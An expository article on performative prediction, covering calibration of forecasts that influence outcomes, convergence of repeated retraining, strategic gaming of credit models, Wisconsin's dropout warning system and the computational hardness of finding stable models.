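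3. Replace the opponent with real people. Publish a forecast for each person, record the outcome and let the algorithm update its rule. However abruptly people respond, they can't do worse damage than an opponent bent on spoiling the forecasts, so the guarantee still holds. The forecaster never has to learn R.
4. Save the rule from every round. For each new person, pick one of the saved rules at random and publish its forecast. The expected error of this mixture is the average error of the saved rules, which is close to the error the forecaster has already observed.

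One suitable algorithm is K29, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast *p*, it adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from similar people who received similar forecasts. A positive total means that outcomes near *p* have tended to exceed the forecasts, so the next forecast should be higher. If the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, the algorithm searches for a forecast at which it is zero. Otherwise it forecasts 0 or 1. When the total is zero, the weighted past errors cancel out, so the new error can't compound them, whether the outcome is above or below the forecast.

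K29 relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 argument did, but it needs the weighted total, which the forecaster constructs, to be continuous, rather than the public's response. For the students, forecasts below 80 would keep proving too low and forecasts above 80 too high, so the algorithm's forecasts would end up hovering around the cutoff.

The method needs a large but not unreasonable amount of data. With ten tests and a million cases, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the average error on each test is at most about 1.2 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, it allows an average error of up to about 12 points within the group. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors could be much smaller.

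Perdomo's method is better suited to the thousands of similar predictions that a school system or hospital makes than to the national economic forecasts that Morgenstern had in mind. It assumes that a forecast can change a person's outcome but not the features that went into the forecast, so it doesn't cover cases where applicants alter their own records to get a better score.

### Perfect calibration with no information

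Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass all of these tests and still be as bad as possible. The example has no features, so the forecaster cannot tell one case from another. The event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is 0.5 or less, and *p* − 0.01 if it is above 0.5. The event's probability is therefore always only one percentage point away from the forecast.

No single forecast is calibrated, because the response jumps over the only place where the two could meet. A random mixture comes as close as anyone likes. Publish 0.5 half the time and a very slightly higher number, 0.5 + α, the other half. The event happens with probability 0.51 in the first half of cases and 0.49 + α in the other. Its average probability is 0.5 + α/2, which is also the average forecast. For any test *c* that varies continuously with the forecast, the remaining error is

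0.005 × (*c*(0.5) − *c*(0.5 + α))

and this shrinks to nothing as α does. The forecasts pass, but they are all about 50 per cent, and the event is a coin toss. They explain none of the variation in outcomes.

The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the average penalty, calculated from Perdomo's response function, for a forecaster who always publishes the same number.

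| Forecast | How often the event happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The calibrated mixture has an error of about 0.25, the worst available, while always forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would cut it to 0.01. Those extreme forecasts remove most of the variation in outcomes by making the event almost never or almost always happen, but like the mixture, they don't explain it. Perdomo calls this steering, and it isn't necessarily desirable. If the event is a student dropping out, almost no students drop out under a forecast of 0 and almost all do under a forecast of 100 per cent, yet both forecasts have the same error.

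The calibrated mixture persists because its own data gives no reason to reject it. Perdomo proves that multicalibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are performatively stable, meaning that none of the alternative models included in the tests would have a lower error on the data the forecasts produced. The alternatives look worse only because nobody has seen the data they would produce.

Perdomo's example depends on a jump, but calibration and accuracy can also diverge when responses are smooth. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts don't influence the outcome. For every such rule, they found cases with a mild, continuous response and a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better than the self-consistent one. Suppose an event has a probability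 of 0.8 − 0.4*p*, the same formula as in the underdog election. The self-consistent forecast of 57.1 per cent has an average squared error of 0.2449, while a forecast of 55 per cent has a slightly lower error of 0.2445. A forecaster paid by the score would therefore have a small incentive to publish the wrong number.

Forecasters who publish a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability face a similar problem. A lender might want sets that contain the true result 90 per cent of the time, but the set "repays or defaults" is always right and useless. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) consider a model that has become stable. They measure its influence by L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee sets that are both reliable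 and informative in every situation. Below 1 a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires a hundred times as much. This too is a worst-case result, so a particular lender with a high L might still get useful sets.

### Checking a metric against outcomes it helped produce

Suppose a regulator approves a prediction model if its forecasts match the outcomes recorded after it went into use. Perdomo's 50 per cent forecasts would pass, even though the forecasts themselves keep the event uncertain. The regulator might reasonably miss this and conclude that the event is hard to predict and that the model has no influence on it.

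Requiring the model to separate high-risk from low-risk people as well would catch this example, but a harmful model can pass that check too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

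In an invented example, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survived six months when the hospital treated everyone. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30 per cent. The gap between the groups widens from 10 points to 30, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A calibration check would show that the model's 50 per cent forecast for the fast-growing group was too high. But if the hospital responds by refitting the model to the new data, the forecast drops to 30 per cent. The model is then calibrated and informative, but using it to withhold treatment still harms patients with fast-growing tumours.

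Poor calibration can also be a sign that a model has helped people. If doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated everybody or nobody, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

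Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an auditor can check stability by looking for a model that fits the current data better. It is harder to find out whether another model would do better once in use, because the current data generally don't show how people would respond to it. An auditor can learn about the response by deliberately changing the forecasts, and *Actions Have Consequences (2026)* proposes this kind of intervention to test whether predictions influence outcomes. The hospital could have kept treating a randomly chosen half of the patients with fast-growing tumours. If 50 per cent of that half had survived and only 30 per cent of the other half, the difference would have shown the harm. Comparing the model's forecasts with its own results could not have shown it.

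## How retraining reaches a stable model

A bank that refits its credit model every year is much like a pollster who keeps correcting a published forecast. The model affects who gets a loan, what interest they pay and how applicants prepare their applications, so next year's data differ from the data it was fitted to. The usual remedy is retraining, which means refitting the model on data from after the last version went into use, but the new version then changes the data again.

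In the underdog election, the pollster's corrections grew smaller each time, and the forecasts approached one that would come true. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found conditions under which repeated retraining approaches a stable model in the same way. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, founded the field of that name.

### Models that change their own data

In this theory, θ (theta) stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weight a credit model gives to an applicant's income. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result from deploying each model, including people's features and outcomes. A loss function scores the error in a single case, for example by squaring it.

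Write Err(φ | θ) for the average loss of a model φ (phi) on the data that appear while model θ is in use. The main definitions are then short:

- The performative risk of θ is PR(θ) = Err(θ | θ).
- θ is performatively stable if Err(θ | θ) ≤ Err(φ | θ) for every available model φ.
- θ is performatively optimal if Err(θ | θ) ≤ Err(φ | φ) for every available model φ.

Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its deployment produces. A model is stable if it has the lowest error of all models on the data that its deployment produces, so a bank that retrains on those data gets the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each model's error measured on the data that model produces.

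The distribution map depends only on the current model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that people therefore respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is a simplification, since real applicants may remember what worked last year.

Economists in 1954 studied a simpler case, a single public forecast with one number for everybody. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a credit model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and that people can change their features as well as their outcomes. High interest may push a borrower into default, which changes the outcome, while an applicant who closes a credit card before applying changes a feature.

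The models may also be too simple to predict perfectly, even when their predictions are kept private. A price forecast that comes exactly true has zero error, so no other forecast can beat it. A credit model nearly always leaves some error, so a stable one may not be optimal, because a different model might leave less error once its own effect on borrowers is included.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

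Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Before each toss the forecaster sees a mark X, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX. The true chance is

0.5 + μX + εθX

where μ (mu) is the part of the bias that exists without any forecast and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the forecast's influence. The coin could stand for a loan, with heads for repayment and a mark of +1 for a steady job. A confident forecast earns the borrower a lower interest rate, which makes repayment more likely.

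Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25. An analyst who fits the model to data from before there were any forecasts finds 70 per cent heads when the mark is +1 and 30 per cent when it is −1, and so sets θ to 0.2. Once that model is in use, its influence adds 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percentage points, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time when the mark is +1. Retraining therefore gives a θ of 0.25, then 0.2625, then about 0.266. Each change is a quarter the size of the one before, and the sequence approaches the stable model, where θ = μ + εθ. Solving for θ gives μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267.

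The performative risk under squared error works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. The table compares the three models.

| Model | θ | Forecast when the mark is +1 | How often heads come up | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

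The stable model is calibrated, since its forecasts match how often heads come up. The optimal model has a lower average error than the stable one, even though it is overconfident, forecasting 90 per cent for something that happens 80 per cent of the time.

The error has two parts. If heads come up with probability *p*, the first part is *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the toss itself and which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the squared gap between the forecast and *p*. These parts are 0.179 and zero for the stable model, and 0.16 and 0.01 for the optimal model. In this example of steering, the optimal model's exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the first part by more than the exaggeration adds to the second.

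An analyst who checked the optimal model against its own results would see that it is overconfident and correct it. Retraining would lower θ from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.275, and eventually to 0.267. Each correction is reasonable given the available data, but together they raise the error from 0.170 to 0.179.

The stable and optimal models can also coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journey-time forecast. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds nine, and every minute that the forecast exceeds 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. A forecast of 36 minutes on rainy days then comes exactly true, because 39 − 0.5 × 6 = 36. Nothing else affects the journey time, so the error is zero and no other forecast can do better.

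### The condition for convergence

Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. Two of them, β and γ, are unrelated to the β and γ in Frankel and Kartik's model, where β is the weight on a metric and γ is gaming ability.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance. If we picture two sets of data as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it travels. If every applicant's income rises by 0.1 units and nothing else changes, the data have moved by 0.1.

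The curvature, γ, describes how sharply the error rises around the best model. At a distance *r* from that model, the slope of the error is at least γ*r*. When γ is large, the error rises steeply, so the best model fits the data clearly better than the models around it. A loss function with a positive γ is strongly convex.

If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss at any given model changes by at most β, the smoothness.

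Perdomo and colleagues proved that if εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After *t* rounds,

distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × starting distance

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that are a distance *d* apart. The data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. Retraining returns the models G(θ) and G(φ), which are a distance *r* apart.

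1. On the data from φ, the slope at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is at the bottom of that bowl.
2. On the data from θ, the slope at the same point can be at most βε*d*, because the data have moved by at most ε*d*.
3. The bottom of the bowl for θ is at G(θ), a distance *r* away, so the slope at G(φ) must be at least γ*r*.
4. Therefore γ*r* ≤ βε*d*, which means that *r* ≤ (εβ/γ)*d*.

Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by εβ/γ or less. The full proof also covers a best model at the edge of the permitted range, where the slope need not be zero. A rule that always shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to a single fixed point. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both where they are and bring them closer together.

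In the coin example β/γ is 1, so εβ/γ is 0.25, and each round did cut the distance to a quarter. Getting a thousand times closer to the stable model takes five rounds at that ratio, 10 rounds at 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99. Even with convergence guaranteed by the theorem, a bank that retrained once a year would need 66 years to get that close at a ratio of 0.9.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this rate is the best general guarantee for retraining that uses only the latest data. They also showed that keeping older data can help. In a related version of the theory, which measures changes in the data differently, training on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds extends the guarantee from ratios below 1 to ratios below about 1.15.

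Including older data helps when retraining overshoots the stable model. In the traffic example, if the first rainy-day forecast is 39 minutes, the trip takes 34.5. Publishing 34.5 leads to a trip of 36.75 minutes, which overshoots in the other direction. The average of those two trip times is about 35.6, closer to the stable forecast of 36 than either. With the coin, retraining approaches the stable model from one side, so older data would slow it down.

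A bank might also be able to skip most of the retraining rounds. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the stable one if outcomes respond linearly to forecasts. The coin's first three values of θ were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. The second increase is a quarter of the first, so ε must be 0.25. Then μ is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.2, and the stable model is 0.2/0.75. In this example, μ and ε also give the optimal model. The shortcut fails if people's response changes between rounds, and with limited data, increases this small could easily be noise.

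### When one of the conditions fails

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Their examples are artificial, but each isolates one cause of failure.

Retraining can fail to reach a stable model when the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast. Suppose the outcome is always 1 when the forecast θ is below 0.5 and always 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. There is still an optimal model, a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25.

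Retraining can fail to reach a stable model when the loss lacks curvature. Suppose the loss is the outcome times θ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome equals εθ for some positive ε. For any fixed nonzero outcome, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If the current θ is even slightly positive, the outcome is positive and the next θ is −1. The outcome then turns negative and the next θ is 1. Retraining alternates between the two ends however small ε is, although θ = 0 is a stable model.

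The loss may also have a kink, where its slope changes abruptly. In one example with strong curvature but no limit on β, retraining with an ε of 0.1 makes the model alternate between 2 and −5. Even if the loss has strong curvature and a limit on β, each round of retraining can move the model further from any stable point when εβ/γ is 1 or more.

An analyst can add the missing curvature by penalising large values of θ, a common technique called regularisation. Adding 0.25θ² to the straight-line loss gives it a curvature of 0.5. With an ε of 0.1, retraining from 1 then gives −0.2, 0.04 and −0.008, and soon settles at zero. However, the analyst is no longer minimising the original error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen penalty and an ε below 1, the resulting model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε). This excess is therefore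 small when the model has little influence.

Changing the loss cannot fix a jump in the data, and such jumps are common because many institutions act on cutoffs, as the school counsellors did. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on a model's influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". The theorem better describes a lender who raises interest gradually with predicted risk than one who rejects everybody above a cutoff.

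### How far the stable model is from the best one

Retraining leads to a stable model, but a bank would usually prefer the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are close together when the model's influence is weak. If L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, then

distance between stable and optimal models ≤ 2Lε/γ

Let *d* be the distance between the stable model and the optimal model. The error is strongly convex and the stable model minimizes it on the stable model's own data, so the optimal model's error on those data is higher by at least γ*d*²/2. Replacing those data with the optimal model's own data moves them by at most ε*d*, which can reduce its error by at most Lε*d*. Since the optimal model's error on its own data can be no higher than the stable model's error on its own data, this reduction must be at least as large as the initial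 difference. Therefore γ*d*²/2 ≤ Lε*d*, so *d* ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the coin, L and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.5. The actual distance between the models is 0.13, and their errors differ by only 0.009. The bound is larger when the curvature, γ, is smaller. If γ is 0.05, the distance could be as much as 40Lε, so the bound is useful only if the model's influence is very weak.

An analyst might instead try to minimise the performative risk directly. This is often harder, because the risk may not be bowl-shaped even when retraining is certain to converge. In the formula for the coin, the coefficient of θ² is 1 − 2ε. Retraining converges for any ε below 1, but if ε is above 0.5 the coefficient is negative, so the risk is hill-shaped and lowest at one end of the range. A search that moves downhill could then end up at the wrong end.

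### Applicants who respond to a credit model

The best-studied application of the theory is strategic classification, in which an institution publishes a model and people alter their features to get a better prediction. Each person weighs the benefit of a better prediction against the effort or expense of changing. In the theory, the data for a given model are the original population with each person's features replaced by their best response and their outcome unchanged. The changes are therefore pure gaming, so someone who closes a credit card to look safer is no more likely to repay.

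Economists who study such games usually assume that the institution anticipates how people will respond to its model and chooses the model accordingly. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the same as a performatively optimal model. A bank that only retrains reacts to last year's gaming, and if the retraining converges, it reaches a stable model. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models therefore also limits how much the bank loses by not anticipating the gaming.

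Perdomo and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on real credit records from Kaggle, a data science competition website. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) reports that they used the records of 18,357 people, selected so that about 45 per cent had defaulted, meaning they had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment. The simulated applicants could change three of the ten features in the records: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. The bank used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default, with a penalty to give the loss function curvature.

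The applicants' response was an assumption. Each wanted a lower predicted risk, and the cost of changing a feature from *x* to *x′* was (*x′* − *x*)²/(2ε). The best response is then

*x′* = *x* − εθ

where θ is the model's weight on that feature. If the weight on open credit lines is 0.3 and ε is 1, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.3 standard deviations. A higher ε makes changes cheaper, and it is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

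Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was very large. In a version with only two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, but retraining swung back and forth when ε was large.

Retraining can converge far above the theorem's limit. In this simulation γ/β is about 0.01, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for an ε below about 0.01, and just one of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried was that low. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later retrained until nothing changed and found the stable model for an ε of 100, about ten thousand times the limit. The limit is exact for the worst possible problem, but a particular bank's retraining could converge with an ε far above it.

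Large values of ε are also unrealistic. With a weight of 0.3 and an ε of 100, every applicant would lower the feature by 30 standard deviations. For a given model, all applicants also change by the same amount, as if they were equally able to game it. The simulation therefore tests whether retraining reaches a stable model, but it doesn't measure how much information unequal gaming destroys.

The simulated applicants also start afresh each year. WhyNot, the software package that contains the simulator, has a setting that lets them build on their earlier changes, but this setting was off in the 2020 experiments.

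*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the credit simulation with a neural network and reports that convergence becomes more difficult as applicants respond more strongly. The 2020 theorem doesn't cover this case, because a neural network's error isn't a bowl-shaped function of its parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues work with a version of the theory that requires the error to be curved only as a function of the predictions, and squared error meets that requirement for any kind of model. Evidence from lenders' retraining would be more convincing than either simulation, but most work in the field is still theoretical, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical*.

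### Updating after every case or in batches

So far each round of retraining has used the complete data produced by the current model. But a real bank sees a limited number of cases, and it has to decide how many to collect before it deploys a new version. Collecting more cases is often easier than deploying a new model. Farina and Perdomo describe a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Users may also have to adapt to each new version.

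In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave a guarantee for limited data, but the number of cases it required grew exponentially with the number of features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found much better guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the model slightly after each case to reduce its error on that case. They compared two ways of using it.

Under greedy deployment, the bank releases the adjusted model after every case. Under lazy deployment, it adjusts the model on many cases before each release. The number of cases between releases *k* and *k* + 1 grows in proportion to *k*ᵃ, where the bank chooses *a*. Both methods converge to the stable model if εβ/γ is below 1.

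The table shows roughly how many times more releases and cases the guarantees require to make the average squared distance from the stable model 100 times smaller.

| Method | Releases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |
| Lazy, *a* = 1 | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| Lazy, *a* = 2 | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Lazy, *a* = 4 | 3 times as many | 320 times as many |

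Lazy deployment with fast-growing batches needs far fewer releases but more cases. These figures are upper limits on what each method needs, so they don't show which is faster on a particular problem.

The strength of the model's influence also matters for greedy deployment, because the influence in effect reduces the curvature from γ to γ − εβ. If β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.9, only a tenth of the curvature remains, and the guarantee requires about a hundred times as many updates as it would without any influence. Lazy deployment avoids this problem between releases, because the data stay the same while the bank adjusts the model. It behaves like full retraining, with small errors that shrink as the batches grow.

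Experimental results were consistent with this. In one experiment, the task was to estimate the average of a quantity when the true average was 10 plus ε times the published estimate. The stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 when ε is 0.2 and 100 when ε is 0.9. Greedy deployment did better when ε was small, and lazy deployment when ε was close to 1.

The credit simulation gave the same ordering. With an ε of 0.001, well within the guaranteed range, greedy deployment worked better. With an ε of 100, where neither method has a guarantee, lazy deployment came much closer to the stable model for the same number of cases. It did better still when the batches grew faster.

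## When influence is strong: cycles, hard computation and mixed models

Retraining is guaranteed to converge when a model's influence on people is weak and smooth. The guarantee fails when a small change in a forecast makes the outcome jump. In an example by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between low and high forecasts forever. The same would happen at a school that gave extra help to every student whose forecast chance of graduating was below 50 per cent, if students graduated with the help and dropped out without it.

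### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Real schools also act on cutoffs. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year a model estimated every middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, family income and school size.

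The department turned these estimates into risk labels, using a cutoff of 78.5 per cent and a margin of error of about 3 points. Students were labelled high risk if their estimate plus the margin was below the cutoff, and low risk if their estimate minus the margin was above it. Everyone in between was labelled moderate risk. The department advised schools to look at the high-risk students first.

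*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the labels affected graduation. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of each boundary, who should be alike in almost everything except the label. Near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Near the boundary between low and moderate risk, the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates suggest that a warning helps, but both intervals include zero, so neither rules out that it has no effect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) overstates this result when it cites the study as showing a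 jump in graduation at the cutoff.

A weak effect would not be surprising. The department gave schools no fixed instructions for responding to a score, and nobody collected systematic data on how schools responded. Perdomo and colleagues summarise an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change.

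The Wisconsin estimates were also too pessimistic. White students given about a 35 per cent chance of graduating, for instance, graduated about 80 per cent of the time. Successful warnings would make the estimates too low, but 45 points is far more than the estimated effect of a label, so most of the error probably had another cause.

If the high-risk label does add about 5 points, some students near the boundary have no forecast that would come true, like the students in the counsellors' example. Retraining would have reacted to this very slowly. The department refitted its models every year on the five latest cohorts with known graduation results. For the 2020–21 eighth-grade model, the most recent of these had been in eighth grade in 2015–16. A label therefore took about five years to affect a new model, and the loop had time to run only about twice before the system ended.

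### A weight that overshoots

Retraining can also cycle when people respond smoothly but strongly. In Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming, κ measures how much gaming would spread the scores if the metric had full weight in the decision. Each year, an analyst refits the weight on the latest data, replacing the current weight β with the best-fitting one, 1/(1 + κβ²).

The table shows the weight in each round, starting at 1. In the last column, the analyst refits on the data from all past years after subtracting each year's average gaming. The average of all past values of β² then replaces the latest β². In round 3, for example, the average of 1² and 0.1² is 0.505, so the weight is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.505), or 0.18.

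| Round | κ = 1, latest data | κ = 9, latest data | κ = 9, all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| In the long run | 0.68 | 0.13 and 0.87 in turn | 0.40 |

Retraining on the latest data settles if κ is below 4. Suppose the weight is slightly off its self-consistent value β. The slope of 1/(1 + κβ²) at β is −2κβ³, so each round multiplies the error by −2κβ³. Since κβ³ + β = 1, this multiplier equals −2(1 − β). It is negative, so each correction overshoots. The errors shrink only if 2(1 − β) is less than 1, which requires β to be above one half. This holds when κ is below 4, because β is exactly one half at κ = 4 and rises as κ falls.

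The two weights in the cycle also follow from simple algebra. If *a* leads to *b* and *b* leads back to *a*, then

*a* + κ*ab*² = 1 and *b* + κ*a*²*b* = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (*a* − *b*)(1 − κ*ab*) = 0. Since *a* and *b* differ, *ab* must be 1/κ, and substituting this into either equation gives *a* + *b* = 1. When κ is 9, the two numbers that add up to 1 and have a product of 1/9 are 0.873 and 0.127. When κ is below 4, there are no such numbers, because their product would have to be above a quarter, and two different numbers that add up to 1 always have a product below a quarter.

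The cycle wastes the information in the metric. When the weight is 0.87, people game heavily and R-squared is only 0.13. The next year the weight drops to 0.13, people nearly stop gaming and R-squared rises to 0.87, but the decision hardly uses the metric. The average squared error over the two years is three times the variance of quality. Ignoring the metric would give an error equal to that variance, and the self-consistent weight of 0.40 would give 0.60 times that variance.

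Including older data prevents this because it averages years of heavy gaming with years of light gaming. But because the extreme first year stays in the data, the weight adjusts slowly and reaches only 0.38 by the tenth round. Pooling just the last two years also works when κ is 9, although the weight first swings through 0.18, 0.84, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.68.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

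With a single weight, the stable value is easy to find even when retraining cycles. An analyst can try a weight, see whether the best-fitting weight for the resulting data is higher or lower, and keep halving the range. But a credit model may have dozens of weights that affect one another.

A stable model often exists even then. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that there is at least one if the sensitivity is finite, the loss function is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts) and the parameters have fixed limits. This holds however strong the influence is, but the proof doesn't show how to find the model. In January 2026, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model becomes hard (PPAD-complete) almost as soon as εβ/γ, the ratio in the convergence theorem, passes 1.

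PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists doesn't give a fast way to find it. Solving one is like looking for a room with no way out in a vast building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and at most one way out. Somebody who starts in a room with no way in and keeps walking can never return to a room they have already visited, so they must eventually reach a room with no way out. However, the walk may be astronomically long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every building.

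A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, since a fast method for solving it would also solve all the others. Another PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone. Researchers have looked for a fast general method for decades without finding one, but they have not proved that none exists.

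Finding a stable model can be hard even when the problem looks simple. For example, the loss can be half the squared distance between the model and the data, and the data can shift linearly as the model changes. If the parameters had no limits, a computer could find the stable model by solving linear equations. The problem becomes hard when each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1, because some parameters may be at 0, some at 1 and the rest in between, and the equations depend on which are which. With 50 parameters, there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 700 billion trillion.

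The accuracy the analyst wants determines how close to 1 the ratio must be. The table summarises the results of Anagnostides and colleagues and a 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas that they cite. In the table, δ is the error the analyst will accept in the stability condition.

| Ratio εβ/γ | Finding a model that is stable to within δ |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, but slowly if the ratio is close to 1 |
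| Up to 1 plus a constant times δ⁴ | A fast method exists, even for very small δ |
| Up to 1 plus a constant times δ | A method exists whose running time grows as a power of 1/δ |
| 1 + 68δ | As hard as finding a Nash equilibrium |

If δ is 0.001, the problem is already hard at a ratio of about 1.07, while δ⁴ is a trillionth. So fast methods work only in an extremely narrow range just above 1.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't rely on any assumption about PPAD. It applies to any algorithm that learns about people's response only by choosing a model and finding out what retraining would return, including cleverer versions of retraining. In the worst case, the number of models such an algorithm has to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if the ratio is barely above 1.

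These results concern the worst case. In the bank simulation, retraining converged even when influence was far above the theorem's limit. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in ordinary strategic classification, but they suspect it may be easier.

### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems, the missing stable model and the hard search, by letting an institution pick one of several models at random for each person. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on all the data the mixture produces.

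No single model is stable for the school with the 50 per cent cutoff, but a random mixture of two is nearly stable. Suppose the school gives a random half of its students a forecast of 0.499 and the rest a forecast of 0.5. The first group gets help and graduates, and the second drops out. Since half the students graduate, the best single forecast for these outcomes is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture's error is 0.2505, so it is stable to within 0.0005. If the school used only one of the forecasts, every student would graduate at 0.499 or drop out at 0.5, and the forecast would be wrong.

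To find a stable mixture in general, an institution can use a standard tool from online learning, the study of algorithms that update after every new case. Regret compares the models that the institution deployed with the best single model in hindsight:

Regret(*T*) = total loss of the models deployed in *T* rounds − total loss of the best single model on the same data

An algorithm is no-regret if Regret(*T*)/*T* shrinks towards zero whatever data appear. In the school example, retraining on the latest outcome doesn't have this property. Its forecasts have a squared error of 1 every time, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had 0.25 on the same outcomes, so the average regret stays at 0.75.

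If the school instead publishes the average of all past outcomes, starting with a forecast of 1, its forecasts are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. The average regret falls to 0.24 after eight rounds and 0.025 after 100. The students' outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1 even as the forecasts settle.

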